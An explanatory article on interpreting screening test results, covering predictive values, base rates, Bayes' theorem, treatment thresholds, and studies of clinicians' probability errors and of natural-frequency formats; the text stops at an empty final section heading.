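# How decision-makers interpret imperfect screening test results

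## What a positive or negative result means

A screening test is a quick check of many people or things, most of which lack the condition in question, to decide which need a closer look. The usual textbook example is the mammogram, a breast X-ray. Courts also use risk scores to estimate which defendants will miss a hearing, and AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Doctors treat diagnostic tests, by contrast, as more or less definitive. Screening tests are typically cheaper, quicker and less invasive than diagnostic tests, but imperfect (Trevethan, 2017, *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*).

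A screening test can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a positive result for someone who doesn't have the condition, and a false negative is a negative result for someone who does. To count these errors, researchers need another way to find out who has the condition, and they call the best one available the reference standard. For breast cancer, it might be a biopsy. The older name was "gold standard", but according to Trevethan, "reference standard" has become more common because some of these checks have doubtful validity themselves.

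Sensitivity and specificity describe how a test performs against its reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the test flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the test clears, and one minus the specificity is the false positive rate. Researchers calculate both from people whose true condition they already know, whereas a patient knows her result and wants to know whether she has the condition. She needs a predictive value. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. Calculating these from sensitivity and specificity also requires the base rate, called prevalence in medicine, which is how common the condition is among everyone who takes the test.

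### A mammogram in counts

*How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reprints a mammography problem that researchers have given to health professionals. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 8 of those 10, so its sensitivity is 80%. It is also positive for 99 of the 990 women without cancer, so its false positive rate is 10% and its specificity is 90%.

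| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mammogram | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Negative mammogram | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The test detects cancer in 8 of the 10 women who have it (first column), which is its sensitivity. Those same 8 women make up only 7.5% of the 107 women with positive results (top row), which is the positive predictive value. A woman with a positive mammogram therefore has roughly a 1 in 13 chance of cancer, even though the test detects four out of five cancers. The chance is this low because there are 99 women without cancer for every woman with it, so a 10% false positive rate produces far more positives than the cancers do.

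Someone who answers "80%" has committed the inverse fallacy, which is mistaking the chance that a person with the condition tests positive for the chance that a person who tests positive has the condition. Trevethan gives the example that a dog is likely to have four legs, but it doesn't follow that an animal with four legs is likely to be a dog. A related error is base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how common the condition was before the test. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, call these two the most prominent errors in problems of this type. Counts from one group of people, like those in the table, are called natural frequencies, and researchers have tested them as a way to reduce such errors.

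Of the 893 women with a negative mammogram, 891 have no cancer, so the negative predictive value is 99.8%. It is this high largely because 99% of the women had no cancer to begin with. A worthless test that cleared everybody would have been right 99% of the time. A negative mammogram lowers a woman's chance of cancer from 1% to about 0.2%. But the two missed cancers are a fifth of all the cancers in the group, so a test can have a very high negative predictive value and still miss many of the cases it is meant to find.

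### The same case in odds

Bayes' theorem is the general rule behind this arithmetic, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the number of cases with the condition to the number without it. For the 1,000 women the odds of cancer before the test are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a given result is when the condition is present than when it is absent. The rule is then a single multiplication:

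odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Mammograms are positive for 80% of women with cancer and 10% of women without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 99 by 8 gives 8 to 99, which is a probability of 8 out of 107, or 7.5% again. Mammograms are negative for 20% of women with cancer and 90% of women without it, so a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 2/9, or about 0.22. Multiplying 1 to 99 by 2/9 gives 2 to 891, as in the bottom row of the table.

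The odds form separates what the test contributes from how common the condition was in the group beforehand. It also shows why neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone. Trevethan cites a test from research on shoulder pain with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 7%. It flags 96% of the people with the condition and 93% of the people without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 1.03 and provides almost no information. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 4/7, which doesn't quite halve the odds, so the rule of thumb that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules the condition out fails here.

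Given the base rate, sensitivity and specificity, Bayes' theorem yields one correct answer, and researchers judge people's readings against it. Hefter and colleagues, for instance, counted a written estimate as correct if it matched this answer, allowing for small rounding errors. By this standard, answers of 15% and 80% to the mammogram problem are both wrong, though a patient would much prefer the doctor who said 15%. The standard is also reliable only if the three figures fit the patient. In practice, a doctor whose patient has found a lump has good reason to start from a base rate above 1%.

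### How the base rate changes the answer

The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal public health institute, published the short guide *Testergebnisse richtig einordnen* (Lein, Leuker and colleagues, 2020) in November 2020, when rapid antigen tests for Covid were new. The guide describes two settings for the same test, which has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. In the first, a country tests its whole population when 0.05% of people have the virus. In the second, doctors test only people with symptoms, 10% of whom have it.

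| Per 10,000 people tested | Whole population (0.05%) | People with symptoms (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the virus | 5 | 1,000 |
| Correct positives | 4 | 800 |
| False positives | 200 | 180 |
| Positive predictive value | 2.0% | 81.6% |
| False negatives | 1 | 200 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.99% | 97.8% |

The two columns have nearly the same number of false positives, but one has 4 correct positives and the other has 800. The likelihood ratio of a positive is 40 in both columns (80% divided by 2%), but multiplying very small odds by 40 still gives small odds. Positive results are more reliable among people with symptoms, but negative results are less reliable, because a person with symptoms who tests negative still has a 2.2% chance of carrying the virus, compared with 0.01% in the whole population. Lein and colleagues concluded that a laboratory PCR test, which looks for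 the virus's genetic material, should confirm a positive.

In mass testing, a smaller share of positives can be false than the first column shows. Gans, Goldfarb and colleagues (2022), in *False-Positive Results in Rapid Antigen Tests for SARS-CoV-2*, studied screening of Canadian workers without symptoms. According to CTV News, more than 900,000 tests produced 1,322 positives, of which 1,103 also had a PCR result, and 462 of those were false. That is 42% of the checked positives, compared with 98% in the first column. Part of the reason must be higher specificity. False positives were about 0.05% of all tests in Canada, whereas the German example assumed 2% of uninfected people. When a condition is rare, raising specificity from 98% to 99.95% makes a large difference to the share of positives that are false, though a reader glancing at a leaflet would probably take both as "very accurate".

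### When a result justifies action

What to do about a woman's 7.5% chance of cancer also depends on how much treatment would help her if she has cancer and how much it would harm her if she doesn't. The action threshold is the probability above which acting does more good than holding back. The classic model comes from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates its derivation.

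There are four possible outcomes, since the patient either has the condition or doesn't and the doctor either treats or doesn't. Put a value on each. Let B be the net benefit of acting on someone with the condition, meaning the value of treating that person minus the value of leaving them untreated. Let H be the net harm of acting on someone without the condition, meaning the value of leaving that person alone minus the value of treating them. If the probability of the condition is p, acting gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. On average it pays to act when

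p × B > (1 − p) × H

and rearranging gives

p > H / (H + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. When B is nine times H, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%, an example that Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) also use in *How do physicians decide to treat*. When B is nineteen times H, it is 1/20, or 5%. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* likewise explains that a 5% threshold means considering an untreated disease 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. The woman with the positive mammogram has a 7.5% chance of cancer, so the doctor should act if the ratio is nineteen to one but not if it is nine to one. The break-even ratio is about 12.4 to one, which equals the odds against her having cancer (99 to 8).

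The threshold for acting depends on the action. Calling a healthy woman back for a second scan does her little harm, so the threshold for a scan is much lower than the threshold for surgery. A 7.5% chance may justify the scan but not the operation, and screening programmes depend on this difference. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the choice of whether to test to the model, replacing the single threshold with two. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two, because its result can change the decision only in that range.

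A correct probability estimate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good decision. A doctor might think a positive mammogram means an 80% chance of cancer when the correct figure is 7.5%. If B is nineteen times H, the doctor is right to act despite the error. If B is nine times H, the doctor shouldn't act but does so because of the error. A colleague who gives the correct figure but doesn't act when B is nineteen times H makes the wrong decision without misjudging the probability. So a study can't show that people made bad decisions if it records only their estimates, or show what they believed if it records only their decisions.

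The formula has limits. B and H contain value judgements, and a patient may weigh the harms of treatment more heavily than the doctor does. The 2018 paper by Djulbegovic and colleagues adds a term for this. It also warns against using the classic formula when the outcome that treatment should prevent is part of the definition of the disease, as with a recurrent blood clot, because the clot is then counted twice, in the probability and in the harm. The 2014 paper tested the model on 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, using written cases of a lung clot and of leukaemia. Fewer of them chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the model predicts, but the instructions had told them the probability above which they should treat, so the result is weak evidence about what doctors do unprompted.

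### When the published figures do not fit the case

The arithmetic so far treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but they come from a study of particular people and can change when the test is used on others. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why. Most conditions vary in degree, and a test is most likely to be wrong about people close to the cut-off. A study that compares very sick patients with clearly healthy people includes few borderline cases, so the test looks more accurate than it will in an ordinary clinic.

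Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a family doctor who wants to test patients with coughs and colds for bacterial infection, which about 10% of them have. One published study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from the orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. With those figures, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection. A second study tested people in the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lowers the chance to 50%, although the test and the base rate are the same. This limits what readers can conclude from the Robert Koch Institute's table, which changes only the base rate. Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses. In about a third of them, sensitivity or specificity changed with prevalence.

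A poor reference standard also distorts the figures. Makers of the German antigen tests advertised sensitivities of 90% to 98%, but they had measured them on samples already positive by PCR. Only about 80% of samples from infected people contain the virus at all, partly because of badly taken swabs, so Lein and colleagues used 80% instead. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a bowel cancer test that looks for traces of blood in stool. Judged against hospital records, the test caught 9 of the 10 cancers. When the researchers allowed for the chance that the records had missed some cancers, the estimated sensitivity fell from 90% to 82%. With so few cancers, the uncertainty is wide, from 57% to 96%, and the result depends partly on what the researchers assumed about the records.

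The bowel cancer data also show that repeating a test can add less certainty than people expect. All 1,309 patients took the test twice. Among the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time, and 63 of those tested positive again. If the errors on the two tests had been independent, about 11 would have. Presumably whatever else was causing the bleeding was still there for the second sample. The second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed. Multiplying the odds by the same likelihood ratio twice would put the chance of cancer after two positives at about 39%. The actual share was 8 out of 71, or 11%, not much above the 6.5% after a single positive.

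Repeated tests can also share errors caused by the equipment. Of the 462 false positives in the Canadian workplaces, 278 came from two sites and a single batch of kits. The Rotman School of Management, where several of the researchers work, attributed this cluster to a likely manufacturing problem. A worker who took a second test from the same box would have learned very little. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends following a first positive with a different kind of test where one exists. In Canada, comparison with PCR exposed the bad batch.

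## Surveys that ask clinicians to estimate the chance of disease

In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 students, residents and senior physicians in the corridors of Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false positive rate of 5%. They asked for the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease, if nothing is known about the person's symptoms. Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 of the others test positive, so the answer is 1 in 51, or roughly 2%. Eleven of the 60 answered correctly, and 27 gave the most common answer, 95%.

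In *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014) repeated the question with 61 doctors and students at a Boston hospital. This time 14 gave the right answer, and 27 again said 95%. Interns and residents did no better than the rest, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. Both samples were small and from Boston, but the result held up in a much larger sample. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) put the question to 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care. The median answer was 95%, and at least three-quarters answered 95% or higher.

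Casscells and colleagues didn't state the test's sensitivity, whereas Morgan and colleagues gave it as 100%. The answer of 95% is wrong whatever the sensitivity, because a value under 100% would only lower the correct answer below 2%.

### The mammogram problem

The physician David Eddy published an early version of the mammogram problem in 1982. In the wording that *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* reprints, the false positive rate is 9.6% instead of 10%, which makes the chance of cancer after a positive result 7.8%. *Explaining computation of predictive values* reports that 95 out of 100 physicians estimated this chance at between 70% and 80%. The 95-out-of-100 figure is famous, but Eddy called his sample informal and said little about who was in it.

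Gigerenzer and colleagues (2007) studied a better-defined group, 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training course. The false positive rate was again about 9%, the sensitivity was 90%, and the correct answer was about 1 in 10. As Hefter and colleagues note, 79% of the gynaecologists got it wrong. There were four options, so random guessing would have done slightly better. Most picked one of the two high options, 81% or 90%, but about a fifth picked 1%, which is too low. Most could answer correctly after the training.

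### What the wrong answers reveal

The inverse fallacy and base-rate neglect lead to different numbers, so a wrong answer can sometimes show which error a doctor made. A doctor who commits the inverse fallacy gives the sensitivity as the answer. A doctor who neglects the base rate entirely treats the disease as having a 50% chance before the test, so the odds afterwards equal the likelihood ratio. In an error similar to the inverse fallacy, a doctor misreads the false positive rate, for example by reading that 5% of healthy people test positive and concluding that 5% of people who test positive are healthy.

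| How the doctor reasons | Casscells's question | Mammogram problem (1%, 80%, 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 2% | 7.5% |
| Gives the sensitivity | 100% | 80% |
| Turns the false positive rate round | 95% | 90% |
| Ignores the base rate | 95% | 89% |

Eddy's physicians, who mostly answered 70% to 80%, probably committed the inverse fallacy. The popular answer of 95% to Casscells's question is more ambiguous. It can't be the sensitivity, at least in Morgan's version, but a doctor could reach it either by mistaking the false positive rate for the chance that someone who tests positive is healthy, or by ignoring the base rate. Either way, the doctor has not used the fact that only 1 person in 1,000 has the disease. Milder neglect of the base rate is harder to spot. Someone who answers 40% to the mammogram problem may have noticed that cancer is rare and lowered their estimate, but by far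 too little.

A more direct check is to vary the prevalence and see whether the answers change. Agoritsas, Courvoisier and colleagues (2011), in *Does Prevalence Matter to Physicians in Estimating Post-test Probability of Disease?*, did this in a randomised trial with 1,361 physicians from all clinical specialties. All of them read about a screening test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Different groups read that the prevalence was 1%, 2%, 10%, 25% or 95%, and one group got no prevalence figure. The correct probability of disease after a positive result rises from 50% at a prevalence of 1% to 97% at 25% and more than 99.9% at 95%.

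Physicians gave similar answers whatever prevalence they were given. In every group, between 67% and 82% chose the band from 95% to 99.9%, which was correct only for a prevalence of 25%. Most chose it even when they were given no prevalence and so couldn't work out an answer. They overestimated the chance of disease at a prevalence of 1% and underestimated it at 95%, so a general tendency to fear the worst can't explain their answers. After allowing for lucky guesses, Agoritsas and colleagues estimated that about 9% of the physicians knew how to work out the answer.

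The trial is stronger evidence of base-rate neglect than the surveys, because each physician was randomly assigned a prevalence. It can't distinguish between the two errors, though, since both lead to an answer of 99% when sensitivity and specificity are equal. The answer ranges were also wide enough to hide small adjustments.

### How common the errors are

Whiting and colleagues searched for every study up to September 2013 that had tested health professionals' understanding of test accuracy, and found 24. Thirteen of them reported the share of participants who gave the correct chance of disease, which ranged from 0% to 61%.

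This range is too wide to show much about doctors in general. The studies used different problems, formats and professions, and the share of people who didn't answer ranged from under 1% to 40%. Most surveyed a single group, with no comparison group. Whiting and colleagues decided against averaging the results, and had no accepted tool for rating the studies' quality. They were more confident about the direction of the errors, finding that most participants overestimated the chance of disease after a positive result. But most of the problems involved rare diseases or fairly weak tests, which leave plenty of room to overestimate. In other psychological research, people given highly informative evidence tend to adjust their estimates too little.

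Not knowing the terms explains only part of the problem. When doctors chose from a list, between 76% and 88% picked the right definition of sensitivity, and the results for specificity were similar. Doctors did worse when they had to define a term themselves. Of 13 general practitioners who had said they understood the terms, only one could define positive predictive value in an interview. Doctors who know what sensitivity means may still not know how to combine it with a base rate.

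### Estimates for four common conditions

The studies described so far gave participants the base rate and asked for the chance of disease after a test result. Doctors usually aren't given the base rate in practice, and Morgan and colleagues wanted to find out at which step their errors begin. Of the 723 practitioners they approached, 553 gave complete answers, and about half of those were residents. Each read four short cases: a woman smoker with fever and a cough, a 45-year-old woman due for a mammogram, a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, and a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain. For each patient, they estimated the chance of disease before the test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians then set the correct ranges from published research.

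| Median estimate (range from the evidence) | Before the test | After a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

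Every estimate in the table is too high, including the pre-test estimates. Applying Bayes' theorem to the median pre-test estimate, with the likelihood ratios from the evidence, shows how much the pre-test estimates contributed to the error in the post-test ones.

| Chance of disease | Positive: Bayes' theorem | Positive: median estimate | Negative: Bayes' theorem | Negative: median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
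| Pneumonia | 91% | 95% | 57% | 50% |
| Breast cancer | 41–63% | 50% | 0.3–1.2% | 5% |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 18–23% | 70% | 5–6% | 5% |
| Urinary tract infection | 69% | 80% | 3% | 5% |

By this standard, the practitioners interpreted several results quite well. If 5% of such women had breast cancer, 50% would be a sensible estimate after a positive mammogram. Their main mistake was starting from 5% when the evidence supported 0.2% to 0.3%. For cardiac ischaemia, however, they greatly overrated the exercise stress test itself.

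Morgan and colleagues also used each practitioner's pairs of estimates to work out the likelihood ratios that person had in effect applied. The pattern was much the same as for the group medians, which don't necessarily describe any one person. For a positive stress test, the median ratio was 21, compared with 2.0 to 2.7 in the evidence. For a positive urine culture it was 9, the same as in the evidence. For a positive mammogram it was 44, somewhat above the published range of 13 to 33.

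Word problems supply the base rate, so they can't detect whether a doctor's estimate of the chance of disease before testing is wrong. A doctor might solve the mammogram problem and still misjudge a real patient's risk. *Generating pre-test probabilities* found that experienced clinicians who read the same cases gave a wide range of estimates.

Some of the gap in Morgan's survey may come from the cases. Residents and hospital doctors see sicker patients than the average clinic does, so they may have learned to expect higher base rates. The man with foul-smelling urine had bacteria without an infection. Guidelines have drawn that distinction more sharply over time, and some practitioners who answered 80% may have been using an older definition. A real mammogram report describes how suspicious a finding looks, but the survey gave only a positive or negative result.

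### Reading a negative result

Researchers have studied negative results much less than positive ones. In Whiting's review, 14 studies gave accuracy figures for a positive result only, one covered only a negative result, and five covered both. Findings differ across studies. In one, participants overestimated the chance of disease after a positive result but judged it correctly after a negative one. In another, they judged it correctly after a positive result but badly after a negative one, and in two more they judged it badly after both.

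The only study limited to a negative result was *The influence of types of decision support on physicians' decision making*, a randomised trial by Sox, Doctor and colleagues (2009). They mailed American paediatricians a case about an infant with a 30% chance of whooping cough whose test had come back negative. The correct estimate was 18%. The 635 paediatricians who replied gave a mean of 41%, and most put the chance above 30%, as if a negative result made the disease more likely. Whiting and colleagues put this share at 56%, while the trial's abstract gives 67%.

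One group received only the case, and others also received the test's sensitivity and specificity. About 40% of the paediatricians given those figures answered exactly 50%, compared with 17% of those given only the case. Some may have committed the inverse fallacy by giving the test's sensitivity as the answer. A fall from 30% to 18% implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, which a test would have if it caught about half of infected infants and rarely flagged healthy ones. Others perhaps wrote 50% to mean "I don't know", though that wouldn't explain why the figures made the answer more common.

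Morgan's practitioners also misjudged some negative results. Their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 5% both before a mammogram and after a negative one, as if the result were uninformative. In the question about a test with 100% sensitivity, a negative result rules out the disease because the test never misses a case, but the median answer was a 5% chance of disease, the same as the false positive rate. The practitioners apparently took "95%" as a general accuracy figure that left a 5% chance of error whatever the result. After a negative stress test or chest X-ray, however, they lowered their estimates by about the right amount.

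### A possible fracture and a near-certain diagnosis

Most of these errors made disease seem too likely. When a disease is almost certain before the test, neglecting the base rate makes it seem too unlikely, as happened in Agoritsas's trial at a prevalence of 95%. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (Parisien, Drost and colleagues, 2026) included a case of this kind. The researchers gave eight scenarios to 142 surgeons, mostly experienced and academic, who each chose from four answers that the team had ranked from least to most Bayesian.

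In this scenario the surgeon is 99% sure that a bone is dead, but a scan with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% comes back negative. The odds that the bone is dead fall from 99:1 to about 5:1, which is still an 84% chance. Most of the surgeons gave the negative scan too much weight. Only 28% called the probability high, while half called it moderate and 22% called it low or unlikely.

Another scenario begins with a 5% chance of a fractured scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. A CT scan with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75% shows a possible fracture, which raises the chance to 15%. Of the surgeons, 11% chose the answer that gave this figure. Another 35% chose to trust the scan over their own impression or to rely on it more.

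Some of the other 89% may have interpreted the scan correctly. The most popular answer, chosen by 54%, was to combine the scan and the clinical impression, "recognizing that a positive CT increases the probability but doesn't make it certain". That is true, and a surgeon who believed the chance was 15% could have chosen it. The 35% who favoured the scan are better evidence of base-rate neglect.

Across the eight scenarios, 85% of the surgeons chose the most Bayesian answer at least once, and 42% chose the least Bayesian at least once. Doing well on one scenario only weakly predicted doing well on another. Parisien and colleagues call this mixed reasoning and suggest that surgeons change their approach to suit the case, but they acknowledge that the scenarios may measure different things. One scenario, for example, asked about two surgeons' conflicting opinions on a slow-healing fracture rather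 than a test result.

### Confidence and experience

A wrong answer may reflect a firm belief or a guess, and the difference matters for teaching because people give up firm beliefs less easily. To try to distinguish the two, Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students of psychology or medicine eight problems, with all figures as percentages, and had them rate their certainty in each answer from 0 to 4. The certainty rating was counted as positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one, so scores could range from −4 to +4.

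The physicians averaged −0.55 and the students −0.83, a difference that could easily be chance. Hefter and colleagues interpret negative scores as a sign of misconceptions, but warn that a negative average doesn't mean people were sure of most of their wrong answers. The physicians don't seem to have been sure of most of theirs, though some may have been confidently wrong. About 77% of their answers were wrong. Even if they had been completely certain of every correct answer, a score of −0.55 would imply an average certainty of only about 1.9 in the wrong ones, just below the middle of the scale.

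All 11 residents in the study had negative scores, compared with about half of the 19 specialists and senior physicians. This could mean that experience helps, or that people who reason well are more likely to become senior. With so few physicians, the difference could also be partly luck.

Larger studies have produced mixed results on whether experience helps. In *The Effect of On-the-Job Experience on Base-Rate Neglect*, medical workers with more years in the job made better use of base rates, while experience made no such difference in other occupations. This suggests that medical workers learn from seeing test results turn out right or wrong, although base-rate neglect remained common at every level of experience. Agoritsas and colleagues found no link between clinical experience and skill, and neither did Parisien and colleagues. In one study in Whiting's review, 29% of newly qualified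 doctors gave accurate estimates, compared with 15% of experienced doctors.

### From the questionnaire to the clinic

Most of this evidence comes from questions that Rottman, Prochaska and Deaño (2016), in *Bayesian reasoning in residents’ preliminary diagnoses*, compare to algebra word problems. Participants receive a few percentages and have to find the formula. Doctors rarely work this way, and some may answer wrongly because of the wording. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* suggests that technical terms in its hypothetical question may have confused participants.

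To get closer to ordinary diagnosis, Rottman and colleagues gave 68 residents at the University of Chicago five realistic cases with symptoms and examination findings but no statistics. The residents divided 100% among the possible diagnoses for each patient, and afterwards estimated how common each disease was on their hospital's general medicine service. If doctors ignore base rates, a resident who thinks a disease is common should be no more likely to diagnose it than a colleague who thinks it's rare.

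Residents who thought a disease was more common tended to rate it as a more likely diagnosis. This was true in 21 of 27 comparisons, more than would be expected by chance, although only three were statistically significant on their own. The effect was small, as Rottman and colleagues had expected, because symptoms matter more than prevalence once a doctor has examined the patient. The study shows that residents use their beliefs about prevalence, but it can't establish whether they give those beliefs enough weight. Their beliefs were only moderately accurate and didn't improve over three years of residency.

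A follow-up with 214 residents and attending physicians could test whether doctors adjusted their estimates by the right amount. Participants estimated a patient's chance of bowel cancer before and after several tests, and also gave their own figures for each test's sensitivity and false positive rate. Their final estimates were fairly close to what Bayes' theorem gives using those figures, but about two-thirds were too high, after both positive and negative results. Doctors thus seem better at updating from beliefs they already hold than from percentages they are given, which fits the pattern in Morgan's survey.

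Doctors sometimes misjudge the chance of disease even when the case is realistic. *Physicians neglect base rates, and it matters* (1996) describes a study in which physicians ignored the base rate in a realistic case and interpreted relevant information differently depending on whether it came early or late. Morgan's cases were also realistic, and the practitioners overestimated the chance of all four conditions.

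Another objection is that doctors usually test people who have symptoms, so a positive result means more than it does in Casscells's question. If a patient's symptoms make the chance of disease 50% before the test, the correct answer for Casscells's test is 95%. A doctor who says 95% may be applying a rule that works for most of the patients she tests. The rule fails in screening, where most people have no symptoms. Casscells and colleagues had also told participants to assume they knew of no symptoms.

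Doctors with real patients can also make the opposite adjustment. *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management* followed physicians who ordered laboratory tests for their own patients. When they had thought disease unlikely, or had ordered the test to reassure someone, they tended to treat abnormal results as normal and take no further action. They adjusted in the right direction, since many abnormal results in healthy-looking people are false alarms, but a doctor who is too sure of her first impression would miss some real disease this way.

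### Whether a wrong estimate changes treatment

As the previous section showed, a wrong estimate does not necessarily lead to a wrong decision. After a positive mammogram, the next step is usually more tests, whatever the doctor thinks the chance of cancer is. But the error would still affect what she tells the patient.

Clinicians' estimates of the chance of disease tend to correlate with their intended treatment. In the whooping cough trial, paediatricians who would have stopped the antibiotic gave a mean estimate of 20%, and those who would have continued it gave 43%. The trial can't show whether the estimate or the decision came first, because a doctor who had already decided to continue might have chosen a higher number to match.

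Morgan and colleagues also asked about treatment. After a negative chest X-ray, 72.5% of practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia. Based on the evidence, the chance of pneumonia was 10% to 19%. By the action threshold in the previous section, treatment is reasonable at 10% if the benefit to a patient with pneumonia is at least nine times the harm to a patient without it, and at 19% if the benefit is at least a little over four times the harm. Many doctors with an accurate estimate might therefore have prescribed them too.

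This defence is weaker for the man with foul-smelling urine. After a positive culture, 71.1% of respondents said they would give him antibiotics, although the evidence put his chance of infection between zero and 8.3%. At 8.3%, treatment is justified only if its benefit to an infected patient is at least 11 times its harm to an uninfected one, and at zero it has no benefit. For cardiac ischaemia, 78.1% would have treated a patient whose chance of disease was between 2% and 11%. These are questionnaire answers, but they suggest that some overestimates would lead to unnecessary treatment.

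Misread statistics can also affect whether doctors recommend screening. For *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?*, Wegwarth and colleagues (2012) described hypothetical cancer screening tests to American primary care physicians. Sixty-nine percent recommended the test when given evidence that five-year survival rose from 68% to 99%, compared with 23% when given evidence that deaths from the cancer fell from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people.

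Only the death figures show that screening saves lives. Five-year survival is measured from diagnosis, so finding a cancer earlier raises it even if the patient dies on the same day as before. Someone who dies at 70 counts as a five-year survivor if diagnosed at 63 but not if diagnosed at 67. Survival also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have killed anyone. The survival figures looked far more impressive, which may explain some of the difference in recommendations. But in separate knowledge questions, 76% of the physicians said that better survival proves that screening saves lives, nearly as many as the 81% who said so of lower mortality.

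There is less evidence of harm to actual patients. WGBH's *Doctors' muddled statistical knowledge may harm patients* (2015) describes an investigation of prenatal screening by the New England Center for Investigative Reporting. The reporters found that some women had aborted healthy fetuses after false positives, and blamed both the testing companies' impressive accuracy figures and poor advice from doctors. These cases show how serious a misreading can be, but the investigation can't establish how often they happen because the reporters were looking for them.

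## Randomised trials of presentation and training

Doctors may get these problems wrong because they reason badly, or because the figures come in a form that is hard to use. Researchers can test the second possibility by giving the same facts in different forms to randomly chosen groups. The form they have studied most is natural frequencies, like the counts of women in the first section. The mammogram problem looks like this in both forms:

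| | Percentages | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 1% | 10 of 1,000 |
| Positive results among them | 80% | 8 of 10 |
| Positive results among the others | 10% | 99 of 990 |
| Cancer and a positive result | 1% × 80% = 0.8% | 8 (already given) |
| No cancer and a positive result | 99% × 10% = 9.9% | 99 (already given) |
| All positive results | 0.8% + 9.9% = 10.7% | 8 + 99 = 107 |
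| Chance of cancer after a positive | 0.8 ÷ 10.7 = 7.5% | 8 ÷ 107 = 7.5% |

With percentages, the reader has to work out that 99% of the women have no cancer, multiply twice, add and then divide. Natural frequencies leave only the addition and division, because the counts already include the base rate. The 10 in "8 of 10" is the number of women with cancer out of the 1,000, which "80%" leaves out.

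Counts have this advantage only if they all come from the same group. Suppose a leaflet says that 800 of 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and so do 100 of 1,000 women without it. These are normalised frequencies, equivalent to 80% and 10%. A reader who adds them up concludes that 800 of every 900 women who test positive, or 89%, have cancer, which ignores the base rate.

### How much natural frequencies help

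The psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage introduced the idea of using natural frequencies in 1995. In their experiments, people solved 16% of problems stated in probabilities and 46% of the same problems stated in natural frequencies. They also tested shorter versions of both formats, which gave only the share of women who test positive and the share who both have cancer and test positive. This raised success with probabilities to 28%, so the number of steps explains some of the difficulty. But success with natural frequencies was still higher, at 50%, even though both short versions needed only one division.

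Many experiments followed, with success rates from 0% to 90%. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) presented a first meta-analysis of 30 papers that had directly compared natural frequencies with probabilities. The final version, published in 2017, covers 35 papers and 9,611 participants. McDowell and Jacobs estimate that 4% of people solve a standard problem when it is stated in probabilities and 24% when it is stated in natural frequencies. These estimates are for a problem without a diagram or other help, which is partly why single studies often report higher rates.

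According to the meta-analysis, diagrams raise success from 4% to 26% with probabilities and from 24% to 47% with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies lead by about 20 percentage points with or without diagrams, but the ratio between the two success rates falls from six to less than two. The comparison of results with and without diagrams is mostly between different studies, so other differences between those studies could explain some of the apparent benefit of diagrams.

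### Why three-quarters still fail

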